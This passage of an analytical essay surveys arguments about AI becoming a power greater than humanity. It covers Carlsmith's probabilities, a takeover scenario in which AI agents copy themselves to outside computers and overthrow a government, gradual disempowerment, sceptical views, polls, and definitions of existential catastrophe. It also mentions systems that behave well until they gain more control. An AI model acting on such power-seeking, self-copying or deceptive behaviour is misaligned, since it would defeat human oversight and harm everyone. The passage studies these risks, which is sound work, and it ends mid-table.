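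Copying an AI mainly benefits whoever controls the chips it runs on. Anthropic considers a future in which a company of 100 people could do the work of an organisation of 10,000 or 100,000. As long as the copies obey, this added capacity makes the company or its government more powerful, while the copies have no more power than Szilard had. Their dependence on chips can also be a weakness, because they stop running when someone cuts the electricity. To gain power of their own, the copies would need to control things that people now control.

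### Seizing control

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out the most detailed argument that AI systems might seize control. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and military strategy, and that can make plans and understand how power works in the real world. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

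| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
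| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Progress in AI alone could justify a change of that size, because treating the first two premises as now certain and keeping the other figures gives about 10 percent.

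Carlsmith gives the fifth premise, the step from ability to power, a probability of 40 percent, which leaves a good chance that people would notice a disaster on the scale of the fourth premise and correct it in time. They might switch off the systems responsible, use other AI systems against them or train better ones. But if the early failures were mild, companies might fix only the visible fault and go on to build more capable systems.

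Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks AI could soon gain power over humanity. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless companies slow down. In Christiano's scenario, as Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the United States government.

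An AI that overthrew a government would pass the second of the three thresholds of power, that of the strongest state. Prevailing over all of humanity would be harder, because the AI would still need people to repair its power lines and replace its chips. Erdil predicts that robots in 2027 will be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, which is far less than running a power grid requires. An AI that took over within a year would therefore have to rule through people, as dictators do, by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

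### Losing control gradually

People could also lose power without any AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they can't function without people. Firms need workers and compete for the money those workers spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can strike, stop buying, emigrate or refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers who want to stay in power have to take this into account.

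AI could weaken each of these. If machines do most of the work, wages become a smaller share of income, and firms earn more by serving other firms and their machines. A state that gets its revenue from taxing data centres has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated. A state with automated police doesn't need anyone's consent to use them. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses reinforce each other, since companies with more economic power can influence laws, which can then speed up the replacement of workers. As in Hendrycks's argument, competition drives the process, so it can happen even if nobody wants it to.

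Countries with large oil revenues give some idea of how this might work. Many of their governments depend little on taxes from ordinary people and give them little say. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its voters kept control of the money. Citizens can therefore keep their power after the state stops needing their labour, at least if their institutions are already strong. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and courts, whereas a fully automated state would not need people for either.

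Unlike Carlsmith's argument, the gradual argument does not require AI systems with goals that conflict with human ones. Systems could produce the outcome it describes by doing exactly what their owners asked. It is less clear that the result would be a non-human agent with a will of its own, since a few human owners might rule everyone else, or nobody might be in charge. The clearest candidate for such an agent is a corporation or state that has replaced its staff with machines, because it would keep running even if every human refused to work for it.

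### Institutions, bottlenecks and bounded services

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

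They also distinguish intelligence from power, much as Szilard's case does. They argue that people's power over the environment comes mainly from technology, and that AI is more technology for people to use. They doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people with good tools at tasks such as forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests, because chance and other people's resistance limit what any intelligence can achieve. They add that organisations rarely hand over important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable on smaller ones, so an untrustworthy AI should fail long before it controls anything vital.

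In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this view for a time of faster progress. They call AI transformative and want more evidence on whether it could improve itself recursively, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, recounts their example from medicine, where AI may find drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that society should rely on many defences, especially resilience, and not only on giving AI systems the right goals.

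In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler suggests that people could have very capable AI without creating a powerful agent. He describes AI as a collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate the cost. Even AI research could work this way, so abilities could grow very quickly without any single system with long-term plans. Customers could also use competing services to check each other, which would make it harder for any one service to gain control unnoticed.

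These arguments are strongest for lawful activity. A company can't sell a drug without trials, however clever its AI, but a thief or a hacker doesn't wait for approval. Slow institutions can even help an attacker. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The main difficulty then became fixing flaws fast enough, rather than finding them. AI helped the defenders here, but an attacker with a similar model could have exploited many of the flaws before they were fixed.

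Requiring AI to prove itself on small tasks first is a good protection against plainly unreliable systems. It helps less against a system that behaves well until it has more control, and it doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because good performance persuades people to hand over more control. Bounded services have a similar weakness, because customers may prefer one agent that takes on a whole project to a dozen services they have to coordinate themselves. Anthropic's staff already delegate hours of work to agents that delegate to other agents. Rival AI systems are a better safeguard if they aren't all copies of one model.

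Narayanan, Kapoor and Drexler make a good case that superior ability doesn't lead to power automatically or suddenly. Their argument is weaker for a system that breaks the rules, and weakest for one that people put in charge because it works.

### Gorillas and conquistadors

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the danger of creating something more intelligent than oneself. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions about forests, mining and hunting. People make most of those decisions for reasons unrelated to gorillas. The number of mountain gorillas has risen since the 1980s, to just over a thousand, because governments and rangers chose to protect them.

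The comparison with gorillas shows that a more intelligent species can dominate a less intelligent one without hostility, but not that intelligence is enough. For most of the past 200,000 years, people with brains like ours were no great threat to gorillas as a species. They became one after they had accumulated tools, farms and guns and grown to number billions, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on technology. But an AI system trained on the human written record starts with much of that accumulated knowledge, so it might need far less time. Gorillas also never designed or tested humans, and had no way to switch them off. People have these advantages over AI, though they could lose them.

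The European conquests of the Americas are a better test in one respect, because the two sides were equally intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and within three years the Aztec Empire had fallen. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that cases like this show how a small group with somewhat better technology and experience can take over a much larger society.

Cortés's steel, horses and guns were not enough to defeat the Aztecs. In 1520 they drove his force out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor. When Cortés returned in 1521, most of his army were soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities, tens of thousands of them, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. An AI would not have the help of a disease like smallpox unless it created one, which an AI with superhuman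 skill in biology might be able to do. It could find allies more easily, since countries and companies already compete to use AI against their rivals. Spain rewarded the Tlaxcalans with privileges, but these eroded over the following centuries while Spain remained in control.

Elsewhere, physical obstacles held Europeans back for much longer. They had traded along the coast of tropical Africa since the fifteenth century but rarely conquered the interior, partly because malaria killed so many who went there. In 1870 they controlled only about a tenth of the continent. By 1914, with the help of quinine, steamboats and machine guns, they controlled about nine-tenths of it.

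## Why the possibility is often discounted

People discount the possibility of a non-human power greater than humanity for different reasons. Some have thought about it and judge it improbable. Others think it likely, but too distant or too hard to influence to be worth their effort. Many have never formed a judgment. Evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous should sway someone who thinks the danger improbable, but not someone who already expects it and believes nobody can prevent it.

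Many people believe in the danger without giving it priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted in late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Some of the voters who expect extinction may not care about it. Others may think it is far off, or that elections can affect food prices but not whether humanity survives.

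Even specialists may have no settled view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Researchers who don't accept the argument for instrumental convergence may never have come across it.

### General reasons for dismissal

Some people raise specific objections, such as that machines can't think, that those who worry about AI project human drives onto software, or that institutions will slow AI's effects. Others give reasons that would count against almost any prediction of this kind.

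One reason people discount the possibility is that nothing has ever overpowered humanity. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has not happened in *n* trials a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 per century. This record is reasonable evidence against dangers that were present all along, such as asteroids or a rival animal species, although we could not have observed a record in which one of them wiped us out. It is poor evidence about AI, because there were no computers for nearly all of that time and very capable AI has existed for only a few years.

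Failed predictions are a better reason for doubt. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Vincent Müller and Bostrom (2016) remark in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that forecasts of human-level AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. This is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but a forecast that gets the date wrong can still be right about the event.

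Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress instead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including experts on the dangers in question and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that in late 2023 AI researchers expected it to take 27 years before AI could solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but it took three.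 However, these surprises were in mathematics and written tests, so they don't show that forecasters also underestimate how easily AI could gain power.

The possibility is also discounted because it resembles religion and science fiction. Both have stories in which an all-powerful being arrives and either destroys or saves humanity, and rebellious machines have been a stock theme since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in 1920. Vivid stories make events seem more probable than they are, and writers choose hostile robots because hostility makes a better plot. The resemblance is therefore a reason to distrust detailed scenarios, but not to reject the general possibility. Most inventions in science fiction have never come true, but H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel of 1914. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine, and within weeks Leo Szilard,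 who had read Wells's novel the year before, thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Another complaint is that talk of an AI takeover distracts from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates this as a formal argument. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

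Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover. Even if the argument were sound, it would only show how to divide attention and money, and the risk could still be real. Uuk, one of the colleagues, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

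The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In a fuller version of this argument, people would have to build a superintelligence, automate the whole economy, give the system access to weapons and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might get resources and allies by trading or persuading, so the safest time to stop is before anyone has built one. That requires every competing company and state to stop, or somebody to make them. The argument shows that people could avoid the outcome, but that doesn't make it unlikely, since more than a million people die on the roads every year and most of those deaths could be avoided too.

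### Explanations of disbelief

In 1950, Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection to thinking machines, which holds that the consequences would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe machines can't think. He suspected it was especially strong among intellectuals, who value the power of thought most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection needed refuting and suggested consolation instead.

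Fear of this kind may explain some expert disbelief, but it does not explain public inaction well. More than a quarter of the voters in The Argument's poll readily agreed that extinction was likely, but went on worrying about other things.

Baum and colleagues suggest a different bias. Civilization looks robust to people living in it while humans dominate the planet, and they may not notice how much its survival depended on luck and a favourable climate. Agriculture and industry each transformed human life in ways that few people beforehand could have imagined. Baum and colleagues admit that they might be making the opposite mistake by underestimating how durable the present order is.

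They also criticise demographers, economists and other scholars for concentrating on the next few decades, often by extending current trends. They compare this to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there. This helps explain why few academics study humanity's possible successors over millions of years. It explains much less about why powerful AI is discounted, because many forecasters expect human-level systems well before 2100, when the United Nations' population projections end.

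### Explanations of belief

People who believe such entities could emerge have biases of their own. Predictions of the end of the world have attracted followers for thousands of years. In the United States, tens of thousands of people expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Believing that one lives at the decisive moment in history is flattering, especially for people who think their own work will determine the outcome.

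Some people in the AI industry may also profit from alarm, because a product that could end the world sounds very powerful. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI and also warn that it threatens humanity. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, have put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 to 25 percent while continuing to build the technology. But commercial interest can also give companies a reason to play down danger. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies did this with their products, and that warnings about AI invite regulation.

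Opinions also differ greatly between social circles. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate, before it began, of about 50 percent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent on a similar question. Most people who attend such an event are already worried about the subject. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all experts on relevant subjects, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

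Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. The correlation alone can't show whether studying the arguments persuades people or whether people who are already worried choose to study them.

At most, these explanations show that a person's belief is no evidence that it is true. They don't show that it is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and an executive has a 60 percent chance of issuing a warning whether or not it is. Hearing the warning should leave the listener's estimate at 10 percent, not reduce it to zero. If a scientist instead had a 60 percent chance of issuing a warning if the danger was real, but only a 20 percent chance if it wasn't, the scientist's warning should raise the estimate to 25 percent.

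Because commercial interests may motivate some warnings about AI, people who speak against their own interests deserve more attention. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise technology companies freely. Commercial interest is therefore a poor explanation of his warnings, though he could still be wrong.

### What researchers and forecasters think

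Grace and colleagues contacted people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them (15 percent) responded. The survey asked about extinction in three ways, and each respondent saw at most one version.

| Event, as worded in autumn 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
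| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Mentioning loss of control apparently made people think of ways it could happen. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events. Any single figure from such a survey is therefore only a rough guide.

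Survey respondents considered eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median rating was below an even chance. More than half thought people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. But 54 percent considered it at least a very important problem that an advanced AI might do exactly what people ask instead of what they want.

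The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the institute surveys repeatedly. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The experts' median answers depended on how fast AI advanced up to 2030. "Slow" meant that AI was still only a capable assistant, and "rapid" that it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

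| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This catastrophe is different from the emergence of a power greater than humanity. A plague that terrorists designed with AI would count as such a catastrophe, but a permanent loss of control without bloodshed would not. The panel also answered in May and June, before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

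In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The definition required a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at most of their non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. If the panel did agree, experts expected it to do so by 2050 and superforecasters by 2047. The 2050 date is the midpoint of the cases in which the panel agrees, so the experts' overall chance of agreement by then is about 40 percent.

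The 2022 tournament offers little help in using forecasters' track records to decide whom to trust about catastrophe. After 38 of its 172 questions had an answer, participants' accuracy on those questions did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk.

### What the public thinks

The public's answers depend even more on wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults whether they were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* reports a sample of 1,202. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers another September poll. YouGov asked about technology in general.

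| Poll of Americans | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune | AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds see at least a moderate risk |
| YouGov | A technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |

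People can be concerned that something could happen without thinking that it probably will. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, so most of the concern is not about machines acting on their own.

Americans' attitudes toward AI are generally negative. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) puts the share who think so at 64 percent. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked different questions and finds that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. In one of them, by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. But Americans are not typical. *Adults worldwide feel more positive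 on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled.

During the same autumn, President Donald Trump went from denying the danger of AI to treating it as manageable without robust regulation. On 14 September the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In October he announced a task force on AI, and in early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". This shift is evidence about American politics and doesn't show how likely the danger is.

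### Acting on disputed probabilities

Governments have to decide what to do while experts disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. Müller and colleagues, the biologists and AI researcher who warned of evolvable AI, quote the 1992 Rio Declaration in their reply to Boudry. The declaration holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues conclude that when the possibilities include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

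That conclusion is much stronger than the declaration, which calls only for measures that are worth their cost. Under a rule of preparing for the worst outcome any expert predicts, the most pessimistic expert would make the decision.

Boudry objects that advocates of precaution count the harm a technology might do but not the benefits people lose without it. He blames precaution for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution, because opposition to nuclear power kept fossil fuels in use. He also blames it for cases of blindness that Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to supply vitamin A, could have prevented. In 2021 several governments suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID-19 itself caused far more clots. But Boudry accepts that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may be an exception, as does Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and leading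 critic of the precautionary principle. Boudry still questions who counts as an expert, since judging whether a machine would have goals takes knowledge of biology and psychology as well as computing.

*The Economics of p(doom)* examines the highest chance of extinction that a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. In the simplest calculation, success with AI makes the future *v* times as valuable as it would be without AI, and failure makes it worth nothing. Building AI is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 1 − 1/*v*. This limit is about 9 percent if AI would make the future 10 percent better, and 50 percent if it would make the future twice as good. Few people would accept a 50 percent risk, partly because doubling someone's wealth usually helps them less than losing everything hurts them.

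The choice is also rarely between building AI now and never building it. Suppose success would double the value of the future, and a ten-year delay would cut the chance of failure from 5 to 3 percent but lose 1 percent of that value. Building now is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.90, and waiting is worth 0.97 × 2 × 0.99 ≈ 1.92. Waiting is slightly better, even though the benefits are large and the risk is modest. Boudry's objection is strong against permanent bans but weaker against delays that reduce the risk.

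Multiplying probabilities by stakes causes problems when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are vast. Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises to return tomorrow with a magical reward if the victim hands over his wallet. However unlikely the victim thinks this is, the mugger can promise a reward so large that the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. Philosophers call the principle of accepting such offers fanaticism.

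The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that fanaticism is hard to avoid. Someone certain to receive something good could trade it for a 99 percent chance of something a thousand times better, which seems wise. They could then repeat the trade, each time losing 1 percent of their remaining chance and multiplying the prize by a thousand. After 1,375 trades, they would have less than one chance in a million of an unimaginable prize. To avoid this, they must refuse a trade that slightly lowers their chance of winning but greatly increases the prize, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

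Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. But a danger with a 1 percent chance of happening this year has only about a 1 in 36,500 chance of happening on any given day, so someone who applied Buffon's threshold each day would ignore it all year.

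This dispute matters less for AI than people often suppose, because most of the estimates are not tiny. Even the sceptics' 0.12 percent is about 1 in 830, and people insure their homes against fires that are about as unlikely in any given year. The dispute matters more when judging how much one person can do. If someone's career lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, multiplying that by eight billion people gives eight lives saved on average, while applying Buffon's threshold gives none.

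## How studies of the long-run future classify and value such entities

If civilization lasts for millions of years, most of those who will ever live are still to come, and many of them may not be human. Anyone who studies the very long run has to decide whether machines that replaced people would count as part of humanity's future or as its end, and how good or bad the replacement would be.

### Four kinds of future

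Baum and colleagues ask what civilization will look like in a million, a billion or a trillion years. They define its long-term trajectory as the path it takes over the entire time it could exist, and they sort the possible trajectories into four classes.

| Trajectory | What happens to civilization | Where a powerful non-human entity could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | It stays broadly as it is | Nowhere, apart from today's companies and states |
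| Catastrophe | One or more events do it great harm | AI gets out of control |
| Technological transformation | Breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course | Enhanced beings or superintelligent machines take the lead |
| Astronomical | It spreads beyond Earth | Digital minds settle other planets |

The classes overlap. An AI that killed everyone and then settled the galaxy would belong to all of them except the status quo.

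Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last. The brightening Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, and mass extinctions have been frequent enough that today's civilization probably wouldn't survive until then. They also expect technology to transform society much sooner.

Even a small risk adds up over long periods. If the chance of leaving the status quo is 1 percent per century, civilization has a 37 percent chance of keeping it for 10,000 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of keeping it for 100,000 years. For a 50 percent chance of keeping it for a billion years, the risk would have to be about 1 in 14 million per century. These figures assume a constant risk, but in practice it could change over time.

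Baum and colleagues limit the status quo to futures in which neither the state of civilization nor its underlying trends change radically. No civilization could meet both conditions for long, because continued growth would radically change its size, and an end to growth would change the trend. If an economy kept growing by 3 percent a year, in line with today's trend, it would be about seven trillion times its present size after 1,000 years.

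The status quo could also end without any new power appearing. Baum and colleagues think people left without farms or factories after a disaster would probably return to farming, but are much less sure they would rebuild industry. Industry arose independently only once, in Britain, and may have depended on cheap fossil fuels that people have since burned. Without industry nobody could build advanced AI, so such a collapse could prevent machine successors.

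### Where non-human powers appear

Baum and colleagues list "runaway artificial intelligence" among the possible causes of human extinction, alongside asteroids and nuclear war. Autonomous technologies that gained control might instead keep people alive in misery, possibly by accident. An AI built to improve human experience could make it worse, because human psychology is hard to specify for a machine. Total human welfare could then fall below zero, meaning that people would on the whole be better off unconscious. Ordinary hardship is unlikely to lower welfare that far, since people adapt well even to bleak conditions.

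Technology could also produce successors who are better off than people. Biotechnology might create new kinds of beings that far outperform humans physically and mentally. Baum and colleagues mention the more controversial possibility that technology could "outright replace humanity with something superior" and so greatly increase the total value on Earth. If machines took over and humans disappeared, this might look just like a catastrophe from the outside. Whether it was one would depend on what the machines were like and what the person judging them valued.

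Digital minds would have an advantage in space because they could do without breathable air, while people would have to live in sealed colonies or remake planets. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that 22 percent of Sun-like stars have Earth-like planets, which would mean billions of places to settle in our galaxy alone.

The settlers couldn't keep multiplying exponentially. A civilization that spreads in every direction at a fixed top speed fills a sphere, so it occupies eight times the volume after twice as long. If it already uses each region as well as it can, its total value grows no faster than its volume. But the civilization could last until the stars stop shining, in about 100 trillion years. The settlers might well not be people, and most of the value of such a future, good or bad, would depend on what they were like.

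### Extinction and continuation at once

Baum and colleagues define human civilization broadly, to include any civilization that traces back to present-day people. Under this definition, if an AI killed every human and carried on by itself, human civilization would continue even though humans were extinct.

The conflict appears in Baum and colleagues' curves. They write that population, economic production and quality of life all fall to zero after human extinction. In a footnote, they allow a possible exception if automated technology kept up production without people, which no technology could do when they wrote. An AI able to replace humanity would be such a technology.

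If an AI killed all eight billion people but kept the factories running, doubled their output every ten years and made more and more copies of itself, civilization could appear to have collapsed or to be flourishing, depending on the measure used.

| Measure | What the curve does |
|---|---|
| Number of humans | Falls to zero and stays there |
| Number of minds, with each AI copy counted as one | Rises |
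| Physical output | Rises |
| Total welfare, if the machines feel nothing | Falls to zero |
| Total welfare, if the machines are happy | May rise far above today's level |
| Total welfare, if the machines suffer | Falls below zero |

Measures of production can also give different results. The International Monetary Fund defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of what final users buy. If the machines only made parts for more machines, and no machine counted as a final user, GDP would be zero no matter how much the factories made.

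Total and average welfare can also move in opposite directions. If a trillion machines with an average welfare of 1 replace eight billion people with an average welfare of 5, total welfare becomes 25 times as large while the average falls by 80 percent. This would be an enormous improvement to someone who cares about the total, but a disaster to someone who cares about the average. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake could judge the change without using either measure.

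Baum and colleagues respond to such problems by asking researchers to choose measures more carefully and describe more in words. A study of machine successors should at least report the number of living humans separately, because a total that includes machines can rise while the human population falls to zero.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Other researchers build a judgement of value into their definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom, so that it can now destroy itself for the first time. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bostrom's definition concerns all intelligent life that originates on Earth. He calls a risk existential if it threatens to end such life prematurely or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential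 for desirable development.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls the two definitions essentially equivalent, because Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for a broader group that includes any new moral agents people give rise to, meaning beings that can respond to moral reasons. Bostrom likewise sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value.

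But *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a case that the three definitions could classify differently. If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved, it would originate on Earth, but it wouldn't be humanity or anything humanity had given rise to. The table applies the definitions to this case and four others.

| Event | Do humans die out? | Does human civilization continue, for Baum and colleagues? | Existential catastrophe for Bostrom? | For Ord? |
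|---|---|---|---|---|
| People slowly evolve into another species, which flourishes | Only as a species | Yes | No | No |
| AI kills everyone and builds a flourishing civilization of moral agents | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI kills everyone and builds something almost worthless | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes control, wastes the future and keeps some humans alive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans die out and an unrelated species later flourishes | Yes | No | No, read literally | Yes |

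In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a superintelligence that conserves *Homo sapiens* as people conserve giant pandas, while creating a future of almost no value. An existential catastrophe therefore doesn't require human extinction. Human extinction also isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe, because a flourishing machine civilization could follow it.

Many people would find it absurd that neither definition counts this last case, in which every person on Earth has died, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to defining existential risk by lost value instead of by human extinction. They argue that such definitions rest on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share, although the field claims to be concerned with humanity as a whole. Whether or not those assumptions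 are right, a low estimate of existential risk under one of these definitions does not necessarily mean a low risk that everyone will die.

The word "potential" causes another difficulty. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1 percent chance of ever overthrowing. If potential means the best future still possible, the dictatorship leaves humanity's potential intact, because people might yet escape. Greaves concludes that expected value is what matters, which weights each possible future by its probability. If life under the dictatorship were almost worthless, expected value would fall by about 99 percent. By the same reasoning, a small chance of regaining control later wouldn't make an AI takeover harmless.

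### Who would fill the gap

MacAskill thinks that preventing human extinction mostly affects which civilization occupies our part of the universe, rather than whether any does. In his essay for Forethought, he gives another species a better than even chance of rebuilding civilization if humans die out. If no species did, or if all life on Earth died, he gives aliens about a 50 percent chance of eventually settling the region.

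These possible replacements make human extinction less bad for the long-run future. MacAskill suggests that preventing it might be worth, for example, 75 percent less than if nobody could replace humanity. This figure assumes that a future led by humans is worth 1, an empty one is worth 0, and any replacement would be as valuable as humans would have been. If another species has a 50 percent chance of replacing humanity, and aliens have a 50 percent chance when it doesn't, the chance of a replacement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Extinction then reduces the expected value of the future by only 0.25.

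The loss from extinction changes if the replacements are better or worse than humans. If their civilization is worth *v* times as much as humanity's and their chance of filling the gap is *p*, the loss is 1 − *pv*, and a negative loss is a gain. The table also covers an AI that replaces humans and is certain to last, so *p* is 1.

| Value of the replacement, compared with humans | Cost if other mammals survive (*p* = 0.75) | Cost if all life on Earth dies (*p* = 0.5) | Cost if AI replaces humans (*p* = 1) |
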